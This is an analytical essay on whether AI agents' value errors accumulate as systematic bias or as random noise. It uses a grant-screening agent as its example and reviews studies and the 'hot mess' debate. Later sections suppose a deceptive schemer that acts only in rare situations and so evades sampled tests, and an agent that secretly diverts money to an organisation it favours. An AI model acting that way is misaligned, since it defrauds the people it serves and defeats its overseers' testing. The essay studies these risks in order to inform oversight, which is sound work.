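# Systematic bias and random noise as models of how AI value errors accumulate

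## What counts as a value error, a bias and noise

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions. On a long task, nobody watches every action. The agent has to make many small judgments about what matters more, and some will differ from those the people it works for would have made. Two simple models describe how these value errors accumulate. In the systematic-bias model, the errors lean the same way and add up, while in the random-noise model they fall on both sides of the right answer and largely cancel. How long people can sensibly leave an agent unsupervised depends partly on which model fits better.

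Suppose a charity lets an agent handle its grant applications for a month. The agent reads 400 of them, scores each from 0 to 100, funds those above 60 and writes the letters. The trustees think an applicant's fame should count for nothing, and the agent gets this slightly wrong, by five points. In one version of the story a familiar name sometimes adds five points and sometimes costs five. In the other it always adds five. The single misjudgment is the same size in both. But in the scattered version the money as a whole goes roughly where the trustees would have sent it, and in the leaning version it moves towards organisations that already have a name. (The cancelling happens in the charity's totals. It does nothing for the applicant who lost five points and the grant.)

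In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. They note that the funder La Caixa already uses language models to pick out weak proposals, with people reviewing the rejections. Their results show both bias and noise. The models scored higher than the human reviewers almost everywhere. In one funding call, the reviewers averaged 4.09 on a six-point scale and Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 4.86. Single scores were also inaccurate, but the average of ten Gemma scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. That is weak, but the correlation between two human reviewers was only 0.24.

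A funder that only ranks proposals can ignore uniform generosity in the scores, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. It should worry about bias that favours some kinds of applicant over others, which human panels have also shown. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reuses applications from the Swedish Medical Research Council's 1994 competition, in which women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores.

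### Value errors and mistakes of skill

A *run* is one stretch of an agent's work, from the instruction until someone inspects or stops it. The charity's month is a run. A *step* is one decision or action within a run, such as scoring one application. A *check* is an inspection of the agent's work by a person, a test or another model.

A *value error* is a decision in which an agent weighs what matters differently from how the people it serves would on reflection. It differs from a mistake of skill or fact. An agent screening grant applications makes a mistake of fact if it misreads a £40,000 budget as £400,000 and rejects the applicant for extravagance. It makes a value error if it reads the budget correctly but rejects the applicant because it treats staff wages as waste, when the trustees regard them as the point of the grant. A rough way to tell the two apart is to give the agent the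 correct fact and see whether its decision changes.

Most of the data on long runs concern skill. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the statistics of bias and variance to the failures of language models, mostly on tasks with a correct answer: science questions, general-knowledge questions, and software bugs where automatic tests check the repair. The researchers chose such tasks with good reason, because bias can't be measured without a target. They also included questions about AI safety, among them one about the model's own disconnection, but when models answered these in free text, they could measure only how much the answers varied. A critical online post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a model that consistently fails for lack of ability has not shown any leaning towards a wrong goal.

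The objection is correct, and it applies far beyond one paper. Results about skill tell us about value errors only by analogy. The analogy is weakest when it comes to detecting errors. A test can catch a broken repair, but a letter that rejects the wrong applicant for a bad reason can still pass checks for accuracy, politeness and timeliness.

The target score is itself hard to define. If two expert reviewers agree at 0.24, there may be no single score that "the people the agent serves" would settle on, even "on reflection", as the definition requires. In practice, researchers average several careful human judgments and treat the distance from that average as the error. Noise is easier to measure than bias because anyone can give the agent the same application twenty times and look at the spread without knowing the correct score.

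### Bias squared plus variance

The everyday vocabulary comes largely from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book on the unreliability of professional judgment. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman defines bias as the average error and noise as the variability of error. His co-author Sibony gives the example of several people guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take. All of them guess too low, and the average shortfall is the bias. Their guesses also differ, and that variability is the noise.

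*Bias* therefore has a sign, and it stays when one averages many errors. *Noise* is the scatter of errors around their average, measured here by the variance. Write the errors as $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and their average as $b$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 \;=\; b^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - b)^2,$$

or in words, mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance. To see why, replace each error by $b + (e_i - b)$ and square it. The cross term $2b(e_i - b)$ drops out of the sum because deviations from an average always sum to zero.

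Suppose the agent's scores contain four invented errors: +6, +2, −1 and +1. Their average is +2, so the bias squared is 4. The deviations from that average are +4, 0, −3 and −1, whose squares sum to 26, so the variance is 6.5. The squares of the errors themselves sum to 42, so their average is 10.5, which equals the bias squared plus the variance (4 + 6.5). In *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a short editorial that applies the book to cancer treatment, Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) write the variance as "noise squared" because they use noise to mean the standard deviation.

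This identity has two limits. It treats each judgment separately, so a unit of squared bias counts as much as a unit of variance, but the two are no longer equally harmful once errors add up over a run. The result also doesn't depend on the order of the four errors above, so the identity can't distinguish errors that came at random from errors that came in clumps.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

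Kahneman and his co-authors split noise into three kinds, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates with examples. *Level noise* is variation between the average judgments of different people, as when some judges give harsher sentences overall than others. *Pattern noise* is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases, as when insurance underwriters price the same policy differently. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Wahid and colleagues give a formula in which the square of the total noise in a system equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared, with occasion noise counted as part of pattern noise.

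All of this assumes a system with many judges. Among the charity's twenty volunteer readers, a harsh reader was one source of level noise, and a lenient reader offset it. If the charity replaces the volunteers with one agent and that agent is harsh, it judges every applicant with the same harshness, so what was level noise becomes bias.

In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony recommends algorithms because an unchanged algorithm returns the same judgment each time, but he worries that it may return the same biased judgment each time. The worry applies to language models more than the recommendation does, because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance, and its judgment of one item can depend on whatever other text it has just processed.

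*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how much a language model's judgment of one item depends on the other items in the prompt. The researchers gave models 2,000 items per task, in batches of 25 per prompt, then regrouped the same items into new random batches. For five small models (4 to 9 billion parameters), regrouping changed 11–22% of decisions about whether a comment was harmful or a student's answer was correct. For example, one model graded a correct answer "correct" on its own but "partial" in one batch, even when the researchers reworded the instruction. In a different batch, the model graded it "correct" again. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would have missed the effect. It was much smaller on an easy task, judging star ratings, where 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed.

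Within that one batch, the model would seem consistently too strict with this answer, but across many batches the answer's grade would vary with the other answers in the batch. A quirk tied to one context therefore looks like bias within that context and like noise across contexts. When an agent works on a long task, each run is one such context.

That single answer does not show that all 25 verdicts in a batch shift in the same direction, which is what would bias a whole run. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which was in fact drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note, Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 0.7 points on average. It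 is unclear how much the number itself contributed, because the note contained other information too, and changing the number within the failing range made little further difference in the models tested for this. Still, an agent that can see its own earlier marks could plausibly start the month harshly and stay harsh.

A small formula keeps these pieces apart. Write the error at step $t$ of run $r$ as

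$$e_{rt} = b + c_r + u_{rt},$$

where $b$ is the bias common to all runs, $c_r$ is the quirk of this particular run (zero on average over many runs) and $u_{rt}$ is fresh scatter at each step. Someone who pools many runs sees a bias of $b$ and files $c_r$ under noise. Someone who has only run $r$ sees a bias of $b + c_r$ and cannot split it.

### Direction and dependence

"Is it bias or noise?" therefore runs two questions together. One is whether the errors share a direction, meaning that their average over all the runs the agent might make is not zero. The other is whether they are *independent*, so that knowing one error tells you nothing about the next. (A constant bias does not by itself break independence in this sense. What matters is whether the scatter around the average comes in clumps.) Either answer can go with either, and the charity's agent could produce all four combinations:

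| | Errors independent | Errors dependent |
|---|---|---|
| **No shared direction** | A familiar name adds or costs five points, afresh for each application. | The first application of the month sets the standard. After a brilliant one the agent marks everybody down, after a feeble one it marks everybody up. |
| **Shared direction** | Now and then, at random, the agent lets a celebrity patron count in an applicant's favour. It never counts one against. | The agent prefers established organisations and treats each award to one as a precedent for the next. |

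The errors in the bottom-left case look like noise because they arrive at random times, but they all push the same way. These *one-sided errors* accumulate even if they are independent. In the top-right case, the errors look like bias because they lean one way or the other within each month, but they have no bias over many months.

Real data often show either whether errors lean in one direction or whether they cluster, but not both. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with an older word-frequency method on proposals to a national funding programme. The model rejected a proposal that the older method kept in 220 cases, and the reverse happened in 94. If the disagreements had no direction, each count would have been about 157. The model also wrongly excluded more proposals, so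 leniency in the older method does not fully explain the difference. But the counts do not show whether the extra rejections were spread evenly across the proposals or came in streaks.

### Across runs and within a run

Dependence comes in two easily confused forms. *Across-run consistency* is the degree to which an agent repeats an error when given the same task again. *Within-run correlation* is the degree to which errors in the same run resemble each other. In the formula above, the within-run correlation is the variance of $c_r$ divided by the combined variance of $c_r$ and $u_{rt}$. If the run's quirk ($c_r$) has a standard deviation of 3 points and the step-by-step scatter ($u_{rt}$) has one of 4 (invented figures), the variances are 9 and 16, so the correlation is 9/25, or 0.36.

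An agent's errors can be consistent across runs without pointing the same way within a run, and the reverse is also possible. For example, an agent might always score application 17 eight points too high and application 18 eight points too low. Across-run consistency is then perfect, but the two errors cancel within each run. Alternatively, the first application of each month might make the agent strict or lenient for that month, as in the table. Rerunning the month with the applications in a different order then changes the sign of the errors, so across-run consistency is low, even though the errors within each month all point the same way.

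Hägele and colleagues measure consistency across repeated attempts. They put the same question to the same model, usually at least 30 times, and count as bias any error that persists in the average answer. By that method, the steady misjudgments of applications 17 and 18 would both count as bias, although they don't harm the charity's budget. The strict and lenient months would mostly count as variance, although each of them skews a month's grants. In a reply under the critical post, a member of the paper's team conceded that they had studied "cross-sample error-consistency", not consistency among the errors in a single transcript. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also treat consistency across runs as separate from accuracy, and find across 15 models that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

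The trustees cannot measure within-run correlation that way. They would have to take many decisions from the same month, score the same applications themselves, and check whether the agent's scores tend to differ from theirs in the same direction. One month is enough to show a bias in that month's run, but it takes several to show whether the bias is always in the same direction.

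## How errors add up over a run

Each funding decision the charity's agent makes puts some money where the trustees would not have put it. Money misdirected to famous organisations counts as a positive error, and money misdirected to obscure ones counts as a negative error. The total error of a run is the sum of these errors, and how fast it grows can depend a lot on how the errors relate to one another.

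### Independent noise and steady bias

Write $e_t$ for the error at step $t$ and $E_n$ for the total after $n$ steps. Start with pure noise: the errors are independent, they average zero, and each has a standard deviation of $s$. Squaring the total gives

$$E_n^2 \;=\; \sum_t e_t^2 \;+\; \sum_{t \neq u} e_t e_u .$$

The first sum has $n$ terms that average $s^2$ each. The products in the second sum average zero, because independent errors agree in sign as often as they disagree. So $E_n^2$ averages $ns^2$, and the typical size of the total is $s\sqrt{n}$.

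When noise "averages out", the average error per decision shrinks as $s/\sqrt{n}$, but the total error keeps growing, though more slowly than the number of decisions.

A bias of $m$ per step (the $b$ of the earlier formula) adds $m$ every time, so its total is $mn$. The two totals are equal when $mn = s\sqrt{n}$, which gives a crossover length of

$$n = \left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2 .$$

In an invented example, an agent misplaces about £1,000 at random in each decision and also favours famous names by £10. In thousands of pounds, this gives $s = 1$ and $m = 0.01$.

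| Steps | Total from bias | Typical total from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Over a hundred decisions, noise adds more to this agent's total error than bias does, so someone who tests it for only that long will conclude that noise is the problem. The point where bias overtakes noise depends on the square of the ratio of noise to bias. Reaching it therefore takes four times as many decisions if the bias is halved, and a quarter as many if the noise is halved.

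The bias also becomes detectable at roughly the crossover. An average of $n$ independent errors has an uncertainty of $s/\sqrt{n}$, which equals the bias $m$ when $n = (s/m)^2$. With $s = 1$, an auditor who scores 100 decisions has an uncertainty of 0.1, which is too large to detect a bias of 0.01.

Navigation engineers have long used the same two growth laws. A gyroscope measures how fast a vehicle is turning, and the navigation system adds up the readings to get a heading. The survey *Efficient Attitude Estimators* (2020) gives a heading error that grows steadily under a constant bias and with the square root of time under random noise. *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021) includes a worse case, in which the bias wanders and its contribution to the spread of the heading error grows as time to the power 3/2, faster than the error from a fixed bias.

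The same arithmetic applies to an agent. If every step shifts the bias by a small random amount $w$, and the shifts persist, the spread of the total is about $wn^{3/2}/\sqrt{3}$. With $w = 0.001$, that is 0.6 after 100 steps but 577 after 10,000, nearly six times what the fixed bias or the noise contributes in the table. *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) concludes that, without a system to contain these errors, they eventually make it impossible for an aircraft to navigate. Engineers can measure a gyroscope's bias by keeping it still, because the correct reading is then known to be zero, but an agent's values have no equivalent resting position.

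### Errors that resemble each other

Now let the errors in a run resemble each other slightly, with a within-run correlation of $r$, and again no bias at all. The products in the second sum no longer average zero. They average $rs^2$, and there are $n(n-1)$ of them, so the variance of the total becomes

$$ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2 \;=\; ns^2\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

With $s = 1$, $r = 0.01$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the variance is 1,009,900 and the spread is about 1,005, compared with 100 if the errors were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice in a single pair of decisions, but it greatly increases the spread because 10,000 decisions make about 50 million pairs.

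Once $n$ is much larger than $1/r$, the spread is close to $sn\sqrt{r}$, so it grows in proportion to $n$, as the error from a bias does. The run's quirk $c_r$ in the earlier formula has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.1 here. Viewed on its own, a typical run therefore seems to have a bias of 0.1, ten times the real bias in the table, but the direction differs from run to run.

Over many runs the quirks cancel by the same square-root law, and there is a crossover here too. It takes $(0.1/0.01)^2 = 100$ runs before the real bias contributes as much to the grand total as the quirks do. That might reassure a foundation that uses a fresh run for every small programme. It does nothing for a charity that hands over its whole budget once. (Whether several copies working side by side would help depends on how much their quirks differ.)

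Two papers suggest that an agent's errors within a run tend to be related. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes reliability measures for long tasks, describes the pattern as "a confused agent tends to stay confused". *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) measures a similar effect by comparing agents' steps with the usual route to a solution. It estimates that one step off the route raises by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step is also off it.

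The 22.7-point effect need not be worse than a correlation of 0.01, because the formula above assumes that step 1 resembles step 9,000 as much as it resembles step 2. If each step directly affected only the next one, the effect would shrink to about 5 points after two steps and 1 point after three. The spread of the total would then be about 1.26 times what independent errors give, however long the run, and it would still grow with the square root of $n$. So how long a correlation lasts matters much more than how strong it is between neighbouring steps. *Capable but Unreliable* also finds that recovery becomes less likely the further a run strays, which would make the effect last longer than in this simple version, although the paper studies departures from a route rather than value errors.

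A lasting correlation between errors most likely comes from something the agent can see for the whole run, such as a note it wrote to itself on the first day or an early mark still visible in the text. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a random earlier score helped lower later marks.

### Random timing, one direction

One-sided errors don't average out, even when nobody can predict their timing. Suppose the celebrity patron from the earlier example adds an undeserved point to one application in a hundred, at random. After 10,000 applications, the agent has given about 100 undeserved points, give or take 10. In general, if an error of size $d$ occurs independently with probability $p$ at each step, the total after $n$ steps averages $pdn$, with a standard deviation of $d\sqrt{p(1-p)n}$. Here the bias of $pd = 0.01$ points per application produces the average of 100, and the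 random timing produces only the variation around it.

Small errors in the same direction added up in the Vancouver Stock Exchange's share index. The exchange calculated the index to four decimal places but printed three, and it cut off the last digit instead of rounding it, up to 3,000 times a day. After 22 months the index was 574.081 points below its correct value of 1,098.892. Floyd (1985) describes the case in *Many a nickle makes a muckle*, an unpublished note based on a Toronto Star report, and Nievergelt (2000) later discussed it in Mathematics Magazine. Floyd checked that the size of the loss was plausible, given that cutting off the fourth decimal loses 0.00045 on average and there had been about a million updates.

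If all ten final digits are equally likely, a million truncations lose about 450 points. Rounding to the nearest value, with exact ties (a final 5) always going up, would have left the index about 50 points too high, because no downward rounding offsets those increases. If half of the ties had gone up and half down at random, the bias would have vanished and the typical total error would have been about 0.3 points. An agent that judges most applications fairly can still be biased in the same way if it settles every close call in favour of the better-known applicant.

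Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found one-sided errors in current language models. They gave 19 models editing tasks followed by the reverse tasks, for example splitting an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the files. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. The documents came from 52 professional fields. After ten round trips, even the best three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted a quarter of the content on average.

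Models completed some round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large failures explain about 80% of the total loss. With GPT 5.4, 55% of runs had at least one by the end. The losses came at irregular intervals, but they tended to accumulate because a later edit seldom restores what an earlier one destroyed.

The loss also slowed during a longer test, with 100 instructions instead of 20. GPT 5.4's score fell below 60%, but roughly two to three times as much damage occurred in the first half of the test as in the second. Some slowing is natural, since a paragraph that has already been destroyed can't be destroyed again. The loss therefore grows in proportion to $n$ only while there is plenty left to damage.

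These were mistakes of skill, but *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) sketches how the same thing could happen to values. An agent repeatedly summarises its notes on what its user likes. A mild preference comes out a little stronger each time, until the agent does something the user didn't want. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible because a summary can easily drop a "usually" or a "slightly", and nothing in the shortened note would lead the agent to restore it.

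### Correction along the way

So far we have assumed that nothing removes an error once it has happened. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) proves that if an agent's expected loss after the next step equals its present loss, so that nothing pulls the loss down, then the variance of the loss can never shrink as steps are added. The assumption is odd when the loss is zero, because a loss can't be negative and the run would therefore have to stay perfect. But the general point holds for totals like $E_n$, whose variance doesn't shrink unless something corrects the errors.

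Now suppose that something does. At each step, a correction removes a fraction $c$ of the accumulated error, and then the agent adds a new error:

$$E_{t+1} = (1-c)E_t + e_{t+1}.$$

(This $c$ has nothing to do with the run's quirk $c_r$.) A bias of $m$ pushes the total up until the correction removes as much as the bias adds. That happens when $cE = m$, so the total settles at $m/c$. For the noise, the variance $V$ settles where $V = (1-c)^2V + s^2$, which gives a spread of

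$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1-(1-c)^2}} .$$

With $s = 1$, $m = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, the bias settles at 0.1 and the noise at about 2.3. Neither figure depends on the length of the run. Without correction, the bias reaches 10,000 and the noise 1,000 after a million steps.

Correction has also reversed their order, making noise larger than bias. It wipes out most of the effect of anything that happened more than a few dozen steps ago, so errors add up only as they would in a short run, where noise is larger. The two would be equal only if $c$ were as low as 0.0002. A quirk that lasts the whole run behaves like a bias here too, and one of 0.1 settles at 1.

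Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, use a model of the same form for teams of language-model agents that write lessons into a shared memory. In their model, each round removes at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the expected error and adds at most $\nu$, so the expected error ends up at or below $\nu/\gamma$. They note that $\nu/\gamma$ is only an upper bound. The error is certain to stay above zero only if harmful lessons keep entering the memory.

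All this depends on the correction aiming at the intended target. If the agent checks its own work and pulls the total towards a mistaken target $g$, the total settles at $g + m/c$. With $g = 20$ and $c = 0.1$, that is 20.1. With $c = 0.5$, it is 20.02, with about half the scatter, so stronger self-correction keeps the total closer to the mistaken target. For example, if the charity's agent believes that fame deserves some weight, it will treat a week in which small organisations did well as an error and "fix" it.

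Chen and colleagues prove a result that explains why an agent can't always reduce its error by thinking harder. They compare two worlds in which the agents write exactly the same notes, but a note that helps in one world does harm in the other. A judge that reads only the notes must accept the same ones in both worlds, so however clever it is, it can't reduce the error in both. A judge that also has a signal from outside, such as a test result, can reduce the error in both. The same reasoning seems to apply to values. Two boards of trustees could give an agent identical instructions but disagree about fame, and the agent couldn't tell which board it was working for by rereading its own reasoning.

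The theorem concerns the worst case, and self-checking did help in the experiments. When agents accepted every lesson, the final error measure was 0.42. When they judged the lessons themselves, it was 0.28, and with an outside signal it was 0.14. The self-judging agents still accepted 34.5% of the harmful lessons, compared with 6.2% for agents with the outside signal. In another test, a resource-allocation game, the best choice changed halfway through. The text-only judge did not detect the change within 20 rounds, while the best version with outside feedback detected it after about one.

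Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report that drift in conversations levels off by itself. They measured drift at each turn as the gap between the word probabilities of a smaller open model and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on the goal. When the smaller models played customers with a fixed goal, reminding them of that goal at turns four and seven lowered the average gap by 6 to 12%.

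The gap tended to fall after turns in which it was high, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a restoring force. Chance alone would also produce this pattern. If each turn's gap is an independent random draw around a fixed level, a high draw is usually followed by a lower one, and regressing the change in the gap on the current gap gives a slope of about −1. The slope for Llama 3.1 70B in an eight-turn rewriting task was −1.05. This result is evidence that the gap didn't build up over a short conversation, but only weak evidence that anything pulled it back.

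A level gap also doesn't show that the total error has stopped growing, because Dongre and colleagues measured how far off each turn was, which corresponds to $e_t$ and not to $E_n$. If an agent favours famous charities by five points in every decision, its error is stable, but the misdirected money grows in proportion to the number of decisions. To bring the total down, a correction has to undo past errors as well as prevent new ones, and $c$ is zero for grants that the charity has already paid and can't recover.

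### Thresholds and single decisions

Harm isn't always proportional to the total error. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* reports that the clock in the American Patriot missile system lost about 0.0001% of the elapsed time. This made the radar's search area shift steadily away from an incoming Scud missile, by 55 metres after 8 hours of continuous running, 137 after 20 and 687 after 100, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

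For most of the first day this made little difference, because the missile was still inside the search area. After about 20 hours of running, the missile was outside that area and the system could no longer track it. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours when a Scud arrived. The battery did not engage it, and 28 American soldiers died. Restarting the system would have reset the error to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. Four days before the attack, the Army had warned users about "very long run times", but hadn't said how long that was.

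A steady bias of $m$ per step reaches a threshold $H$ after $H/m$ steps, so someone who knows both numbers can predict when the failure will happen. The timing can't be predicted this way when the errors are random noise. With $s = 1$ and a threshold of 100, about 16% of runs will be above the threshold after 10,000 steps, but about 32% will have crossed it at some point, since roughly half of the runs that reach it are back below it at the end. If crossing the threshold bankrupts the charity, later errors in the other direction won't undo the bankruptcy.

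A single error can do permanent harm. For example, an agent that values openness more than privacy might publish an applicant's medical history, which can't then be made private again. Errors of this kind are best measured by the chance of completing the run without one, and survival curves show how the chance of having avoided one falls as the run goes on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns against assuming that this chance falls by the same proportion at every step, because failures cluster.

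Errors can also fail to cancel because they affect different people. In Hidden Brain's interview *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman describes an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters' quotes for the same risk to differ by about 10%, but they differed by 55%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'* gives an example in which one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700. The two errors don't balance out, because the company loses the customer with the high quote and loses money on the policy with the low one.

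If the harm of each decision is the square of its error, the total harm over a run of $n$ decisions averages $n(m^2 + s^2)$, where $m$ is the bias and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $s = 1$ and $m = 0.01$, the bias accounts for about one ten-thousandth of the total, however long the run is. The same agent can therefore have a bias problem in the charity's accounts and a noise problem for the applicants. Kahneman and his interviewer also discuss a Miami court where one judge granted asylum to 88% of applicants and another to 5%. Replacing both with a judge who granted it to about half would barely change the court's average, but it would change the outcome for a great many applicants.

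## The case that value errors are mostly noise

Some researchers think the errors of advanced AI will mostly be noise. On this view, when a capable system does something its makers didn't want, it will usually be acting incoherently rather than pursuing a goal of its own, and a second attempt would go wrong in a different way. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) set out this "hot mess" theory in an essay and later co-authored *The Hot Mess of AI*, which tested it on language models.

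### The hot mess theory

The essay responds to a well-known worry about superintelligent machines, in which the owner of a paperclip company asks one to make as many paperclips as possible and it overthrows governments to cover the planet in factories. Sohl-Dickstein argues that this story depends on a rarely stated premise, that the machine is "supercoherent", meaning that its behaviour fits a single goal far better than any person's or institution's does. Humans are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage themselves. He also observed that when the language models of 2023 misbehaved, they did something badly thought out, which often depended on small details of the prompt or on chance, and they almost never had a clear alternative goal.

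He hypothesizes that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. In a footnote he restates this in terms of bias and variance. He expects variance to dominate the errors of a superintelligent AI, whereas the paperclip story assumes that bias will.

To test the hypothesis, he asked 14 acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to help with a survey. Some listed 60 animals, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing what he hoped to find. Among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence.

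The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. He also suggests that it could mislead because people may see incoherence wherever they can't follow a plan. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that we don't understand.

If the theory is right, he expects harm like that caused by industrial accidents or misinformation, not a takeover. He also expects fewer surprises, because a muddled machine would be visibly muddled at every stage of its development, while a machine with a subtly wrong goal might cooperate until the error started to matter. The charity's trustees could then learn a lot from a trial month about the months that follow.

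A commenter on a forum copy of the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* restates the argument as a syllogism: a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, powerful agents are less coherent, and so the weaker agent is safe. The commenter calls this obviously wrong. Sohl-Dickstein had already conceded part of the objection. He describes an agent's effective capability as roughly its raw capability times the fraction that it applies coherently, so effective capability can rise while that fraction falls. If raw capability grows tenfold and the coherent fraction drops from 0.8 to 0.4 (invented figures), the agent becomes five times as effective. The objection therefore holds against the conclusion that incoherent AI is less dangerous, but it doesn't affect the claim that the errors will be scattered.

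### Why a language model might not pursue one goal

Another argument is based on how language models work. A dynamical system is anything whose present state governs what it does next, such as a pendulum or the weather. A language model is also a dynamical system, with some randomness, because it repeatedly reads the text so far and adds a word or part of a word. An optimiser is a special kind of dynamical system whose steps keep bringing it closer to some target.

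Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not optimisers by construction, so training has to both make them optimisers and give them the right target. They think it is unclear which of these training will do more reliably as models grow. They add that optimisers of a fixed quantity have "measure zero" among dynamical systems, meaning that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one. They illustrate a typical failure with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

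*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, answers the "measure zero" claim with an argument that he had Claude Opus 4.5 write. Systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, as do systems that can do arithmetic, yet language models can do both because training doesn't pick a system at random.

A member of the paper's team replied that this was the point. Developers have to work hard for every such property. They work on making errors rarer and do little to influence how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance.

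That seems a fair account of what AI companies do, but it weakens the argument. If nobody steers the mixture, dynamical systems theory gives no particular reason to expect the errors to be mostly variance, and only measurement can settle the question.

Another commenter offers a better reason to connect scattered errors with safety. An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it knows the best route to that goal. If it took on a new wrong goal every day, it would keep undoing its own work. Scattered errors from a very capable system are therefore some evidence that it isn't competently pursuing a wrong goal.

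### Error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues measure the mixture with a single number, *error-incoherence*, which is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance over repeated attempts:

$$\text{error-incoherence} \;=\; \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}} .$$

An error-incoherence of 0 means that every attempt makes the same error, while 1 means that the attempts differ but their average is correct. If the four errors in the earlier example (+6, +2, −1 and +1) came from four attempts at scoring one application, the error-incoherence would be 6.5/10.5, or about 0.62.

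The incoherence score is the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't depend on how large the error is. RobertM imagines an almost perfect model, with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, that scores as extremely incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. He asks why a high score should reassure anyone. The team member replies that the score is meant to separate the type of error from the amount, and that it is better for the error to be mostly variance, because a wrong goal would then differ between copies of the model and over time.

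Whether that is reassuring depends on what the variance consists of. Suppose that in a fraction $p$ of runs an agent does one particular harmful thing, and that otherwise it behaves exactly as its users want. Count the harmful act as 1 and good behaviour as 0. The average outcome is $p$, so the squared bias is $p^2$. The variance is $p(1-p)$, and the two add up to $p$. Therefore

$$\text{error-incoherence} \;=\; \frac{p(1-p)}{p} \;=\; 1-p .$$

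Suppose that in one month out of a hundred, the charity's agent secretly diverts money to an organisation it favours, and that it never takes money away from that organisation. Its error-incoherence is 99%. After a thousand months, it has made about ten improper payments, all to that organisation. These errors don't cancel because they all go in the same direction, but they count almost entirely as noise under this measure.

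If the developers had cut the error rate from 20% to 1%, the score would have risen from 80% to 99%, but the remaining errors would still have caused harm in the same direction. A high score can therefore mean that the attempts scatter around the right answer, or that the agent occasionally does one specific bad thing.

The paper's scores for multiple-choice questions exaggerate this effect because they use a logarithmic measure of error instead of squared error. A wrong answer that a model gives outright in 40% of its attempts scores above 99.9% on the logarithmic measure, but would score 60% with squared error. Asking models to state a probability for each option reduced the problem on the science questions, but on the multiple-choice safety questions the models simply picked an answer.

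Variation can also be deliberate. A good poker player bluffs at random, and as one commenter points out, the measure would count the resulting differences between games as incoherence.

The same arithmetic helps with a dispute about deception. RobertM complained that the paper assumes away "deceptive schemers", models that behave well during testing and pursue another goal when they can. The team member disagreed, arguing that a schemer's failures would count as bias because it reliably brings about an outcome its makers don't want. RobertM had already told another commenter that a schemer would look "incoherent" but friendly during the measurement.

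A schemer's errors can be systematic and still be measured as noise, depending on which situations testers sample. If testers recreate the exact situation in which the schemer acts, it acts every time and the error is pure bias. If they sample situations broadly and it acts in 1% of them, noise accounts for 99% of the pooled error. Thirty such attempts would also have a 74% chance of missing the behavior entirely. Hägele and colleagues used about 30 attempts because their averages over many questions stabilized at that number, but they note that more attempts at a single question can keep producing rare answers.

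### How the researchers tested language models

In the summer of 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Newer models have since replaced these, so someone would have to repeat the measurements before applying them to a current agent.

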